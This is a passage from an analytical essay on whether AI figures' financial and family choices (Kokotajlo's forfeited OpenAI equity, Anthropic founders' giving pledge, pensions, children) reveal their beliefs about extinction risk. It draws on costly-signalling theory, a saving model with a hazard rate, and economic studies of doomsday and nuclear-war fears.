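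By that account Kokotajlo lost nothing, but this hardly weakens the evidence, because what a choice reveals depends on what the person expected when he made it. If he was certain OpenAI would carry out its threat, he was prepared to lose 85% of his family's wealth, and if he thought there was an even chance it would back down, his expected loss was still over 40%. Few people would accept either for a cause they didn't believe in. Someone who guessed that the company would be too embarrassed to take the shares would have expected to lose much less, but Kokotajlo would have needed great confidence in that guess to risk so much on it.

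His refusal could have had motives other than fear of extinction. He might have objected on principle to any lifelong gag, as many people with no view about AI would. He might also have wanted to work as a critic. He later founded a nonprofit that forecasts AI development and became one of the industry's best-known critics, which the agreement would have made very awkward. The reason he gave was distrust of OpenAI, which someone could feel while thinking the overall risk modest.

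In June 2024 he told *The New York Times* that he put the chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity at 70%. If he already thought so in April, and if most of that 70% was extinction within a few years, the shares were worth perhaps a third of their price to him. Giving them up looked reckless to his former colleagues but would have looked more reasonable to him, which is the difference between believers and others that Spence's test requires.

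The exit terms also made other people's behaviour harder to interpret. William Saunders, who had worked on OpenAI's superintelligence alignment team, answered "no comment" in early 2024 when people asked why he had left. While the terms were in force, former employees might have stayed silent because they were calm or because they were protecting their shares, so their silence wasn't good evidence that they weren't worried.

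### The founders' promise of 80%

Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised far more money than Coxon or Kokotajlo ever had. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay on the risks of AI, Amodei (2026) announced in January that they had all pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. Anthropic confirmed the pledge in its October prospectus, but limited it to 80% of each founder's personal equity in the company. The difference is small while nearly all their wealth is in Anthropic shares. In *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, Sataua (2026) calculated that the pledge was worth about $79 billion at the latest private price. At the listing price of $83, 80% of the founders' 1.69 billion shares was worth $112 billion.

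The founders have not yet given most of this away, and nobody can make them. Canelakes reports that the prospectus contains the phrase "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent and leaves the timing, amounts and recipients open. Lawyers have good reason to insist on such wording, because false statements in a prospectus carry legal liability. An unconditional promise that the founders would donate $112 billion could get the company sued if one of them changed his mind. So the wording is not a sign that they intend to break the promise, but it does mean that the promise fails Spence's test, because a founder who intended to give nothing away could have made it just as easily.

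A founder who broke the pledge would still face years of hostile headlines and might lose the respect of employees who had given away their own shares. But the 80% Amodei pledged is worth about $15 billion, and many people would put up with bad headlines to keep that much.

The pledge also lets the founders keep their control. Each founder has a say over the special share that outvotes the other shareholders, as long as he keeps 2% of the ordinary shares he held at the listing. Sataua points out that a founder could therefore give away 98% of his stake and still have that say. Amodei wrote in his essay that the people at the forefront of the AI boom should be willing to give away their power as well as their wealth. In February, Fortune (2026) quoted him as "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with the concentration of power in AI. Giving up control would have been a greater sacrifice for him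 than giving up money, because nobody with $19 billion can spend more than a small fraction of it on himself. However, the trust that elects most of the board does put some limit on the founders' power.

Amodei has already made one gift that he can't take back. The prospectus lists him with 245 million shares, but 4.6 million of these belong to donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity from which a donor can recommend grants. The donated shares are about 2% of the total, or 2.3% of the shares he has promised to donate, and were worth roughly $380 million at the listing price. According to Lichtenberg, Amodei's stake is the largest of the seven founders' if these shares are counted and the sixth-largest if they aren't. He still votes the donated shares under agreements with the funds.

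*The Giving Pledge at 15*, a 2025 report by the Institute for Policy Studies, estimates that US tax relief can return as much as 74 cents of each dollar a very rich person donates. The institute is a left-leaning research group that wants higher taxes on wealth. If Amodei got the maximum relief, his $380 million gift cost him about $100 million. The gift is still good evidence that he means to give, and it makes the larger promise more believable, but a generous person who thought AI was harmless could have made the same gift.

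The founders' interest in charity also seems to be much older than their fortunes. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, recalls that he and Amodei discussed which charitable causes could do the most good on a car journey when they were doctoral students, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). Kaplan told the story in 2025, when he was already rich, and people tend to remember the past as neater than it was. If the story is true, the founders might well have made this pledge after getting rich from something unrelated to AI.

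Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and early investor in Anthropic, did more than pledge. In 2025 he and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit so that they wouldn't personally profit from it, a spokesperson told *The New York Times*. The transfer makes it harder to accuse them of talking up AI's dangers for money, which matters because they fund AI safety work through their grant-making organisation, Coefficient Giving. It probably didn't change how they live, since they remain rich from Facebook. But unlike the founders, they can no longer change their minds about giving the money up.

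### The employees' scheme

Ordinary staff have a more binding arrangement. Canelakes reports that about half of Anthropic's employees take part in its share donation programme, and that the company adds three shares for every share pledged by longer-serving staff and one for every share pledged by newer staff. TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion of stock and that the company would add about $53 billion. If both figures are right, longer-serving staff made about two thirds of the pledges by value. The $23 billion is about a tenth of the $232 billion in shares that employees reportedly held when trading began.

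A three-to-one match makes giving unusually cheap. An employee who wants a charity to receive $400,000 has to give up only $100,000 of shares, before any tax relief. People who already planned to give have a strong reason to accept the offer, whether or not they fear AI. Half of the staff take part, which shows that many of them care about charity, or at least see a good deal, but not that they are worried about AI.

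The employees' gifts are better evidence than the founders' pledge in one respect. An employee who has put shares into a donor-advised fund has given them up, and for someone with a few million dollars, giving away several hundred thousand can mean a smaller house. The gifts are tiny next to $15 billion, but they are a larger sacrifice in the sense that matters for Spence's test. They signal generosity, though, rather than a belief about catastrophe.

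Anthropic has also set aside 846.8 million of its own shares, 5% of the company, for a Public Benefit Fund. They were worth about $70 billion at the listing price. The founders own about a tenth of the company, so they would bear around $7 billion of the cost if the fund gives all of it away. For now, a company that Anthropic owns holds the shares, and Anthropic has not said when it will distribute them. Because this was a company decision, it is even weaker evidence of what the people who run Anthropic privately fear.

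### Fifteen years of the Giving Pledge

Many billionaires have previously made promises like the founders', and their record of keeping them is poor. Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett launched the Giving Pledge in 2010. Signers promise to give at least half of their wealth to charity during their lives or at death. By 2025, 256 individuals, couples and families had signed, including Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Sam Altman signed with his husband in 2024.

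The Institute for Policy Studies calculated the share of their wealth that American signers had given away, counting both what they had given and what they still owned. Of the 22 who had died, eight had given at least half, and only one, the duty-free magnate Chuck Feeney, gave away his whole fortune while he was alive. Some of the other estates are unsettled, so the count of eight may rise. Among the living signers from 2010, only Laura and John Arnold had given at least half, having given an estimated $4.76 billion and kept $2.93 billion.

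Part of the reason is that the fortunes grew faster than their owners gave. The 32 original American signers who are still billionaires were 283% richer than in 2010, or about 9.4% richer each year. At that rate, a signer has to give away more than 8% of their wealth every year to stop it growing. Zuckerberg and his wife Priscilla Chan were more than 4,000% richer. Anthropic's founders may have the same problem, since a founder who gave away half their shares while the price doubled would be as rich as before.

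Much of the money that signers give takes a long time to reach anyone. The original signers had given an estimated $206 billion, but about 80% of it went to private foundations, most of which can spend it slowly. Donor-advised funds have no required annual payout.

Signing the pledge doesn't even separate generous billionaires from the rest very well. George Soros never signed and has given away 76% of his wealth, while Buffett, who helped found the pledge, has given away 30%, although his total of more than $60 billion is larger in dollars (Fortune, 2026). Signers also don't always regard their promise as settled. Thiel reportedly urged Musk to abandon the pledge because Gates would otherwise give Musk's money to "left-wing nonprofits" (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth*).

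If Anthropic's founders keep their pledges at the same rate as Giving Pledge signers who have died, a little over a third of them will do so. There is reason to expect better, since Amodei has started early and the founders work among people who take giving seriously and would notice a failure. But they have promised 80%, which is harder than the Giving Pledge's 50%. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". He still thinks AI donors have reason to be quicker, because their wealth comes with a sense of "extreme peril".

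### What a pledge says about catastrophe

Amodei explained the pledge by warning that wealth could become concentrated enough to "break society", and wrote that wealthy people have an obligation to help solve the problem. Fore notes that he compared Musk's fortune of nearly $700 billion with John D. Rockefeller's, which it exceeds even before AI has had most of its effect on the economy. This concern had little to do with extinction, since AI could cause the harm even if it worked perfectly and did exactly what its owners wanted. In the opening pages of the same essay, Amodei rejected the idea that doom is inevitable and wrote that he believed deeply in "our ability to prevail". Given his explanation and the rest of the essay, the pledge is not a sign that he either expects catastrophe or feels safe.

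A pledge to donate money later cannot show confidence in the future, because it costs less to someone who doubts that the day to pay will come. If a founder privately thought there was a 90% chance of extinction before he had to hand over any money, pledging 80% of his shares would cost him, in expectation, a tenth of what it would cost someone who felt safe.

When he gives is more revealing. Suppose a founder wants to do as much good as possible and expects his shares to grow by a fraction g each year. Let h be the hazard rate, the yearly chance of extinction. A dollar he keeps for another year will be worth, on average, (1 − h) × (1 + g) dollars to charity, so he should wait only if

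(1 − h) × (1 + g) > 1.

If the shares grow at 9.4% a year, as the Giving Pledge fortunes did, a donor should wait unless the annual risk of extinction is above 8.6%, or 59% over ten years. If he expects 25% growth, he should wait unless the ten-year risk is above 89%. A donor who took Amodei's highest figure, 25%, to mean the risk over ten years would put the annual risk at only about 2.8%, so he could justify keeping his shares.

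This assumes that his gifts make no difference to the risk. If he thinks research or better laws could prevent a catastrophe, he should fund them early, because such work takes years and is useless once the catastrophe has happened. Large early gifts from the founders to AI safety would therefore be some evidence that they take extinction seriously. The evidence would be better if the money went to groups with no ties to Anthropic, which might criticise the company or press for rules that hurt its business. Anthropic has given $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, but that money came from the company and is about 0.04% of what the founders have personally promised.

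It is too early to draw much from how slowly the founders and their staff have given, since lock-ups still cover most of their shares. Adam Nash, who runs the donor-advised fund provider Daffy, says people working in AI are already giving. If Anthropic's staff do turn out to give sooner than earlier technology donors, the reason could be fear of a short future, but it could also be the match or the chance to reduce the tax bill on sudden wealth with a large donation in the same year.

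In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that at least one of Anthropic's co-founders would donate within weeks to Trump Accounts, a federal savings programme for children, AsiaOne reports. The gift would suggest that the donor isn't sure AI will kill everyone by 2030, since the children generally can't withdraw the money until they turn 18. It would still make sense to a donor who put the risk at 25%, because the children would have a three in four chance of growing up to spend it. The donor might also want goodwill from the government that regulates Anthropic, which the gift would bring this year.

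## Retirement savings, children and other long-term plans

If a belief about extinction changes anything in a person's finances, it should change how much they save for later. The probability of extinction cancels out when an investor compares two assets, but it matters when someone decides whether to pay into a pension, save for a child's education, have a child, or give to charity now rather than in ten years. Someone who died in a catastrophe in 2032 would lose their pension but would already have had this summer's holiday. Yudkowsky's 2030 bet with Caplan was a small example of this kind of choice.

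### How much less should a worried person save?

The odds of catastrophe that AI researchers gave during the public panic of September 2026 were 10%, 20% and sometimes far higher, according to Axios. To work out what such a figure should do to a household's budget, we first need to turn it into a hazard rate. If P is the chance of extinction over ten years, and the danger is the same at every moment, the hazard rate is

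h = −ln(1 − P) ÷ 10,

where ln is the natural logarithm. A 10% chance over ten years gives a hazard rate of about 1.05% a year, 25% gives 2.9%, and 99% gives 46%. These rates work like continuously compounded interest, so 46% a year means a 37% chance of extinction in the first year. For small risks the two figures are almost the same.

The standard rule for saving goes back to Frank Ramsey, who published it in 1928, two years after he worked out how to read probabilities off bets. With a risk of extinction added, it is

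growth of spending = (r − ρ − h) ÷ γ.

Here r is the interest rate after inflation, and ρ (rho) is impatience, the percentage by which a person values enjoyment less for each year she has to wait. γ (gamma) measures how quickly extra money loses its value to her as she gets richer. If γ is 2, a 1% rise in her spending makes another dollar worth about 2% less to her.

A dollar she saves earns a return of r, but she discounts it by ρ because she is impatient and by h because she may not be alive to spend it. If r is larger than ρ + h, she gains by moving some spending from this year to next. Each dollar she moves makes next year's dollars less valuable to her and this year's more valuable, so she stops when moving another would bring no gain. Her planned spending then grows by (r − ρ − h) ÷ γ a year.

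If γ is 2, the hazard lowers that growth by about 0.5 percentage points a year for someone who puts the risk at 10%, 1.4 points for 25% and 23 points for 99%. The table shows the result for a 35-year-old who can earn 4% after inflation and whose ρ is 1%. Its last column gives the chance that a baby born today reaches 18 if extinction is the only danger.

| Chance of extinction over ten years | Hazard rate | Planned growth of spending | Planned spending at 65, compared with today | Chance a newborn reaches 18 |
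|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1.5% a year | 157% | 100% |
| 10% | 1.05% | 1.0% a year | 134% | 83% |
| 25% | 2.9% | 0.1% a year | 102% | 60% |
| 50% | 6.9% | −2.0% a year | 55% | 29% |
| 99% | 46% | −21.5% a year | 0.2% | 0.03% |

Someone who puts the risk at 25% should plan to spend about as much at 65 as she does now. Her wages will have stopped by then, so she still needs a pension, though a smaller one than someone who sees no danger. Someone who puts the risk at 99% should spend almost everything within a few years. We would therefore expect an ordinary pension from a person who holds Hubinger's 10%, or Amodei's 25% even if that covered only the next decade, but it would be very hard to explain from a person who holds 99%.

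Even someone who saw a household's accounts could not confidently tell moderate fear of extinction from ordinary impatience, because ρ and h enter the rule in the same way. A person with no fear of AI and a ρ of 3.9% would save exactly as much as the person in the table who fears a 25% risk and has a ρ of 1%. People's patience varies by more than the gap between those two values of ρ.

The rule also predicts very little about a founder with $19 billion, who does not need a pension. Researchers and campaigners on ordinary incomes are better test cases.

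### People who don't expect to need a pension

Nate Soares is the clearest example. He is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, and the two wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares told *The Atlantic* in 2025 that he didn't put money into his 401(k), the usual American workplace retirement account (Wong (2025), *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*). He said on a podcast in 2026 that he had not contributed for a decade, and he agreed when the host asked whether he thought there was more than a 50% chance that humans wouldn't be around in ten years (Gioino (2026), *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*).

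The account is weaker evidence than the headline suggests, because Soares opened it at Google, which he left in 2014, and American workers can't keep paying into a former employer's plan. His statement that he does not save for retirement at all is more informative. Under the saving rule, he should still put something aside at a 50% risk, since he should want to spend about half as much at 65 as he does now. Either his estimate is well above 50%, which fits the argument of his book, or he thinks his old account and a state pension would be enough.

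If Soares secretly thought AI was safe, not saving for retirement would leave him poor in old age, so his conduct is a reasonably costly signal of what he believes. No outsider has seen his accounts, but it would be odd to keep up a false claim for years. He doesn't run an AI company, but he is evidence that people can act on a high estimate of the risk of extinction, and we can compare the leaders' choices with his.

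By one person's recollection, an alignment researcher at a party in London in 2022 told another guest that nobody at his organisation paid more than the minimum into a pension, despite the government's incentives, because they all doubted they would need it. Many British workers who have never thought about AI also pay only the minimum, so the reason he gave is better evidence of his colleagues' beliefs than the payments are.

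A computer science professor told a festival audience that there was a 99% chance that AI would make humanity extinct in about ten years. The psychologist Paul Bloom asked him afterwards whether he saved for retirement or for his children's education, and the professor avoided the questions. Bloom suspected that the man's views had no effect on how he lived.

People often don't want to discuss their money with a stranger, and Bloom conceded that it was none of his business. But if the professor had emptied his pension, saying so would have helped him persuade his audience, so his silence is some evidence that he was saving as usual. If he was, the most likely explanations are that he had never worked out what 99% implied, or that he meant something closer to "very worried".

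### Expecting death, expecting abundance

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, doesn't pay into a pension either, but he has given different reasons at different times. In 2023, in his late twenties, he said he wanted to be financially ready for an armed conflict or other disaster that AI made possible. He wanted his money to be "more liquid" than it would be in a 401(k), according to Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution*. Two years later he told Wong that he expected everything to be fully automated by the time he could draw a pension, if people were still around.

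In 2023 Hendrycks was worried about a survivable collapse, in which cash would be useful. In 2025 he mostly expected an economy in which a pension would be unnecessary, and he added extinction as a possibility. Someone who knew only that he had no retirement savings might have guessed any one of these three beliefs.

The economist Anton Korinek, who studies AI at the University of Virginia, and his wife Sharon had decided by 2023 not to save for college for their children, then eight and six. She told Marketplace that people looked at them as if they were crazy. The couple thought a degree would be pointless because AI would be smarter than most humans by the time the children grew up, not because they expected the children to die. They spent some of the money on an extra, very expensive holiday. A couple who expected a catastrophe might do the same, so the spending alone doesn't show which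 outcome they expected.

Economic theory explains why expecting AI to bring wealth and expecting it to bring catastrophe can have the same effect on saving. People generally prefer steady spending to a lean decade followed by a lavish one, so someone who expects to be far richer later will want to spend more now. Someone who expects to be dead by then will want to do the same. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) uses this reasoning to predict that either belief would affect asset prices if enough investors held it.

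Elon Musk argues that abundance will make retirement savings unnecessary. "Don't worry about squirreling money away for retirement in 10 or 20 years," he said in January 2026, because "it won't matter". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*, reports that he expects AI and robots to produce so much that everyone can have whatever they want. By June he was predicting that money would stop being relevant. His interviewer, Peter Diamandis, asked whether it was losing its value just as Musk became a multi-trillionaire, and Musk replied, "Yeah, pretty much" (Rogelberg (2026), in *Elon Musk says money 'will stop being relevant' in the future*).

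Musk's pension advice doesn't reveal a fear of catastrophe, though he has put the chance of one as high as 20%. The advice rests entirely on the abundance he predicts if catastrophe is avoided, and he would presumably give it even if he thought extinction impossible. He also has a commercial reason for promising abundance. Rogelberg notes that he wants 80% of Tesla's value to come from its humanoid robots, which the company has repeatedly been late to produce. Giving the advice also costs him nothing, because he will still have a fortune of over a trillion dollars if he is wrong, while listeners who followed it will be short of money in old age.

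Expecting AI to transform the economy can also be a reason to save more. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) presents a model in which households expect AI to take over human labour and so accumulate more wealth beforehand, since people who expect to lose their wages will need to own assets. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents another model, in which economic growth jumps from 2% to 11% and the safe interest rate nonetheless falls to near zero. If everyone rushed to spend, the rate would rise. A researcher at an AI company who is saving hard could therefore be calm about AI or preparing for a world in which only the owners of capital do well.

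Health choices distinguish fear of death from hope of abundance better than financial choices do. Someone who expects extinction within ten years has little reason to give up smoking, but someone who expects AI to cure most diseases in that time has a strong one, because surviving until then could add decades to her life. One commenter on the forum LessWrong reported finally being able to explain to their parents why they should take better care of their health than before. The timing of pleasures such as travel can also help distinguish the two expectations. Someone who thinks AI will make travel cheap and keep people young can wait to see the world, while someone who expects to die soon has reason to go now.

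### Planning for the outcome in which one survives

In *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?*, posted on 18 November 2026, Annapurna (2026) asked LessWrong users whether any of them had stopped saving, begun working less or started on a list of things to do before superintelligence arrives. The two people who replied both thought it a bad idea. One was trying to be more careful with money, and argued that even a person who is 80% sure of dying within two years has to plan for surviving. Two replies are a small sample, but the argument is common among people who worry about AI. Card players call it playing to your outs, which means assuming that the cards you need will come, because nothing you do matters if they don't.

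The argument is correct about what to plan for, but it doesn't justify an unchanged plan. If γ is 2 and we ignore interest and impatience, someone who accepts the 80% figure should plan to live on about 45% as much after the two years as during them. She should save something, but much less than her neighbours do. At a 25% risk over ten years, the same calculation gives 87%, which is close enough to normal that many people wouldn't bother to adjust. Playing to one's outs therefore explains why a moderately worried person has a normal pension, but not why Bloom's professor would have one.

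Tax rules and employers' contributions also give people who expect a catastrophe reasons to save. Many American employers match each dollar an employee puts into a 401(k), up to a limit, and an employee would have to think extinction very likely for that to be a bad offer. Savers can also withdraw their own contributions to a Roth IRA, an account funded from taxed income, at any time without a penalty. A person who was certain that the world would end in 2030 would lose nothing by keeping her spare cash in one until then. A Roth IRA would also have addressed much of Hendrycks's worry about getting to his money in a disaster.

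People can also keep saving for retirement out of habit. A payroll deduction continues until someone cancels it, and most people who believe they should rethink their finances never do. Spouses often disagree about AI, and a pension is usually a joint decision. So the surprising choice for a worried person would be a deliberate new commitment, such as choosing to lock up a large sum for thirty years. Few reporters have looked for such commitments, and people don't tend to mention them unprompted.

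### Children

*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) models both the risk of one's own death and the risk of human extinction. A parent who expects to die young may keep saving because the children can use the money. In the model, having descendants can therefore offset at least part of the impatience caused by the risk of an individual's death. Extinction would kill the children too, so that risk always makes people more impatient. Parents who take extinction seriously thus have a stronger reason than most people to change their plans.

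Some people have changed their long-term plans because of AI. Nikola Jurkovic writes in *Mourning a life without AI* that he had hoped to raise a family in a world like the present one and now probably won't get to. He thinks it more likely than not that AI will have killed every human within 20 years, and puts his overall p(doom) at about two thirds. Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign OpenAI's exit terms, has written that he has no second child because he came to think advanced AI was much more likely to arrive by 2040. He also thinks another child would get in the way of his work on reducing the risk, so lack of time may have mattered as much as fear.

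Even Jurkovic's reasons are mixed. He expects that if humanity survives, life will change so much that having children might mean something quite different, so he would grieve for an ordinary family life even without the risk of death. One reader told him he simply didn't want a family under those conditions, but another thought anyone who expects his partner and children to be killed soon can reasonably say he can't have one.

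Others with equally bleak views have made the opposite choice. A person who had worked at Soares's institute for four years, and who described its staff as about the gloomiest forecasters there are, was expecting a baby that year. In *Raising children on the eve of AI*, Julia Wise explains why someone might have children despite such views. She thinks a reasonably happy life cut short is better than no life, and that most children have a pretty good time from about the age of one. Her older children told her they were glad to be alive even if humans didn't last much longer. In the 1980s, a friend's parents asked their priest whether it was right to have a child when there might be a nuclear war, and he said yes. Economists were then beginning to ask whether the same fear made Americans save less.

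A parent who answered the question *Would you have a baby in 2024?* described suddenly feeling, a month after their first child was born, that having the child would have been worth it even if the world ended the next day. For someone like that, having a child is rewarding almost at once, so it hardly counts as a long-term plan. One of Jurkovic's readers also pointed out that before industrial times about half of all children died before they were 15. According to the table, a newborn has a 60% chance of reaching 18 if the risk of extinction is 25% a decade. Those are better odds than pre-industrial parents had, though those parents had little contraception and so weren't choosing as freely as people do now.

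Sam Altman and his husband, Oliver Mulherin, had a son in February 2025 and were expecting another child in 2026, according to *Sam Altman says his highly disciplined daily routine has 'fallen to crap'* (Munis, 2026). Two men have to plan to become parents, so this was a considered decision, and Altman made it when he knew more about AI than almost anyone. He talks as if his son will grow up, in a world where every computer has always been smarter than the boy. For a time he also wrote his son letters about his work, presumably for him to read when he was older, but he stopped when he realised that a court could demand them.

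Altman's decision to become a parent is mild evidence that he doesn't privately expect everyone to die in the next few years, because some people who do expect that have decided against children. It doesn't show whether his p(doom) is closer to 1% or 25%, and he has never published a figure to compare it with. It can't rule out a much higher number either, since some people expect the worst and have children anyway.

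*Sam Altman says colleagues are glad he's a dad now* (Smith, 2025) reports that Altman told Bloomberg becoming a father had "totally rewired" his priorities. He said many people were glad he was having a child because they thought he would make better decisions for humanity. Altman replied that he had really wanted to get it right before, too. Their point was about what he wants rather than what he believes. A father has more to lose if AI goes wrong and may be more careful as a result, even if his estimate of the danger stays the same.

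Musk's children are even weaker evidence of what he believes. He has at least 14, and the oldest were born a decade before he became known for warning about AI. He also says that falling birth rates threaten civilisation, which gives him a motive for having children that most parents don't have. His campaign about birth rates is, if anything, slightly better evidence of his expectations, because someone who thought AI would soon end the human race would have no reason to worry about its birth rate. But the campaign is also consistent with putting the chance of catastrophe at 20%, because birth rates would still matter in the other 80% of futures.

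### Investing in a longer life

In 2023 Altman told *MIT Technology Review* that he had put $180 million into Retro Biosciences, a company that hopes to add ten healthy years to the human lifespan. He said that this and a larger investment in the fusion company Helion had taken all his ready money. A treatment for ageing would be useful to him mostly from about 2070, when he will be 85, so the investment looks like evidence that he expects the world to last that long.

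If he put the risk of extinction at 25% a decade indefinitely, humanity would have about a 26% chance of lasting from 2023 to 2070. Retro would then be unlikely to benefit him, although he might still have backed it for profit or to help people who are already old. Research that slowed ageing in the next decade would benefit them long before it benefited him.

Assuming a constant risk simplifies the algebra, but few people in AI believe the risk will stay constant for ever. Amodei called his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* because he thinks humanity is going through a dangerous phase it can come out of. On that view, the risk might be 25% over the next ten years and close to nothing afterwards. Humanity would then have a 75% chance of reaching 2070 and the same chance of reaching 2170. The person in the table who believes in a 25% risk would plan to spend about 36% more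 at 65 than she does today, rather than 2% more, so her pension would look even more ordinary.

If the danger is temporary, leaders would discount every plan whose benefits come after it has passed by the same 25%, whether the date is 2040 or 2090. Someone who expects a dangerous decade followed by extraordinary medical progress has good reason to want to be in reasonable health when that decade ends. Such a person could fear AI and also pay for research into living to 120. A commentator who finds that combination absurd is assuming that the risk keeps accumulating.

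## Studies that tested beliefs against financial choices

Commentators on AI leaders usually rely on a single piece of evidence, such as a ranch, a pension or a resignation. Economists have tested whether choices reveal beliefs across whole groups, by comparing people who probably held a belief with similar people who probably didn't. No one seems to have done this for AI executives, but researchers have tried it with mortgage traders, chief executives, Americans afraid of nuclear war and members of a doomsday movement. Their results give a fair idea of when conduct reveals a belief.

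### A prophecy with a date

Harold Camping, a Californian radio preacher, taught that the world would end on 21 May 2011. *The economics of faith* (Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment with some of his followers before that date. The economists offered each person choices between $5 immediately and a larger sum, up to $500, four weeks later, after the predicted date. They made the same offers to a group of Seventh-day Adventists, who also expect Christ to return but set no date for it.

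Nearly all of Camping's followers preferred the $5, no matter how large the later payment was. The Adventists were willing to wait for much smaller payments. Someone who trusts the experimenters to pay but takes $5 today over $500 next month is acting as if the world has at most a 1% chance of lasting until then.

This is much better evidence than Yudkowsky's 13-year bet with Caplan because the wait was short. Even someone who discounts money at 20% a year would want only about 1.4% extra to wait four weeks. The Adventists also help to rule out distrust as an explanation, since they had as much reason as Camping's followers to doubt that the money would arrive.

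The experiment included only a few dozen people across its two groups. The choices are also hard to interpret. The economists' own theory treats faith as something people want to have, as in Pascal's wager, because believing might bring an eternal reward. A follower who thought there was a 10% chance that Camping was wrong would lose $45 on average by taking the $5, but he might accept that loss to avoid acting like a doubter. Taking the $5 could therefore reflect near-certainty, or loyalty worth at least $45 to someone who was less sure. Either way, it is hard to believe that most of these people were only pretending.

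### Fear of nuclear war

In the late 1950s, Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, joined the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force on nuclear strategy. In his 2017 memoir, *The Doomsday Machine*, he recalled that he and another young economist there didn't join the generous pension plan because neither expected to live long enough to collect.

Ellsberg's decision to ignore his employer's pension plan in 1959 is the nearest historical match to Soares's neglected 401(k). He had access to secret intelligence, but some of it was wrong. American intelligence had greatly overestimated the number of Soviet long-range missiles, and Ellsberg learned in 1961 that there were about four. He died in 2023, aged 92. His survival doesn't prove that the risk was small, since the world may have been lucky, but his choice is much better evidence of his fear than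 of the danger. We also don't know how many other men in their twenties ignored their pension plans that year for reasons unrelated to nuclear war.

Economists later looked for the same behaviour in the whole population. *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (Slemrod, 1986) argued that a greater threat of war shortens people's horizons and makes them less willing to put off spending. It measured the threat with the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* moves closer to midnight when its editors think the danger has grown. It found that Americans saved less in years when the threat seemed greater.

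The editors had moved the Doomsday Clock only eleven times by 1984, so the result depended heavily on a few changes, any of which might have coincided with something else that affected saving. The clock also reflects the views of a few experts, which savers may not share.

In 1990 Slemrod compared rich countries instead. Where the share of people who thought a world war likely was 10 percentage points higher, the private saving rate was about 4 points lower. That difference is too large for fear alone to explain. Each additional frightened person would have to save less than a calm one by about 40% of their income, and most households don't save nearly that much to begin with. Countries where more people feared war must have differed in other ways too.

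Russett and Slemrod's *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (1992) used telephone surveys from April and October 1990 to study individual beliefs. People who said they were more afraid of nuclear war were less likely to be saving and more likely to be drawing down their savings, and they planned to save less. The pattern held after controlling for demographic, economic and psychological differences.

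These surveys are the closest research has come to testing whether fear of a general catastrophe changes saving, and they found that it does, a little. But they relied on what people said about both war and their own saving, and someone in a gloomy mood on the telephone might give a gloomy answer to both questions.

The national figures don't fit well either. Russett and Slemrod cite Gallup polls in which 52% of Americans in late 1983 put the chance of a world war within ten years at 50% or more, compared with 29% in 1989. If fear of war strongly discouraged saving, Americans should have saved more as that fear declined, but the personal saving rate was lower in 1989 than in 1983. Rising share prices and falling interest rates may well have hidden a small effect of fear. Still, about half of Americans said that a world war was at least as likely as not and carried on saving. Almost the same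 share told YouGov in 2025 that AI was likely to destroy humanity.

### People who expect to die early

A belief about one's own death should affect saving much as a belief about extinction would, and it is easier to study because researchers know how long people live. *YOLO* (Heimer, Myrseth and Schoenle, 2019) surveyed nearly 5,000 people about their own chances of survival. Young people were too pessimistic and old people too optimistic. A typical 28-year-old man had a 99.4% chance of living another five years but thought it was 92.8%.

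In a standard model of lifetime saving, these mistaken beliefs led the young to save 26% less than they would have with accurate beliefs, and retired people to spend their savings 27% more slowly. The model matched actual spending much better with the mistaken beliefs than with accurate ones. In the survey, people who expected to live longer tended to save more.

The 26% comes from the model, not from measuring how much any group cut its saving. Careless answering may also explain some of the pessimism. A man whose true chance is 99.4% has almost no room to err upwards, so random mistakes pull the average answer down.

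The 28-year-old's estimate implies an annual risk of death about 1.4 percentage points higher than the true one, equivalent to adding a 13% chance of death over ten years. That is slightly more than Hubinger's 10%. An ordinary young man who has never heard of AI risk may therefore be saving as little as someone who shares Hubinger's view and is realistic about other risks of death.

Heimer and colleagues could only observe that some people expected to die sooner than others. Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited brain disease that usually begins in middle age, comes closer to a real experiment because chance decides who inherits the gene. A child of an affected parent has a 50% risk, and a genetic test shows whether they carry the gene. Emily Oster, Ira Shoulson and Ray Dorsey compared people who had started with the same risk and then learned their results. They reported in 2013 that carriers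 got less education and less job training. A 10% shorter life expectancy was associated with about 10% lower college attendance.

Chance determined who inherited the disease, so earlier wealth, patience and temperament can't explain the gap between carriers and non-carriers. Early symptoms or grief might explain some of it, because the disease can affect thinking before diagnosis.

The same three researchers found that most people at risk of Huntington's never take the test, though it is cheap and accurate. Those who weren't tested were too optimistic about their own health, and they made decisions such as when to retire as if they didn't have the gene. With a real risk of up to 50%, they should have planned for something between having the gene and not having it. The researchers argue that people hold on to hope because it makes life more pleasant, even when it leads to worse decisions.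 These findings make it harder to infer people's beliefs from their conduct.

An AI executive could similarly be honest in saying that he calculates a 25% chance of catastrophe, yet plan for his family with an expectation closer to zero. His pension would reflect that lower expectation, but this would be more a failure to apply his stated belief to himself than an attempt to hide a belief from the public.

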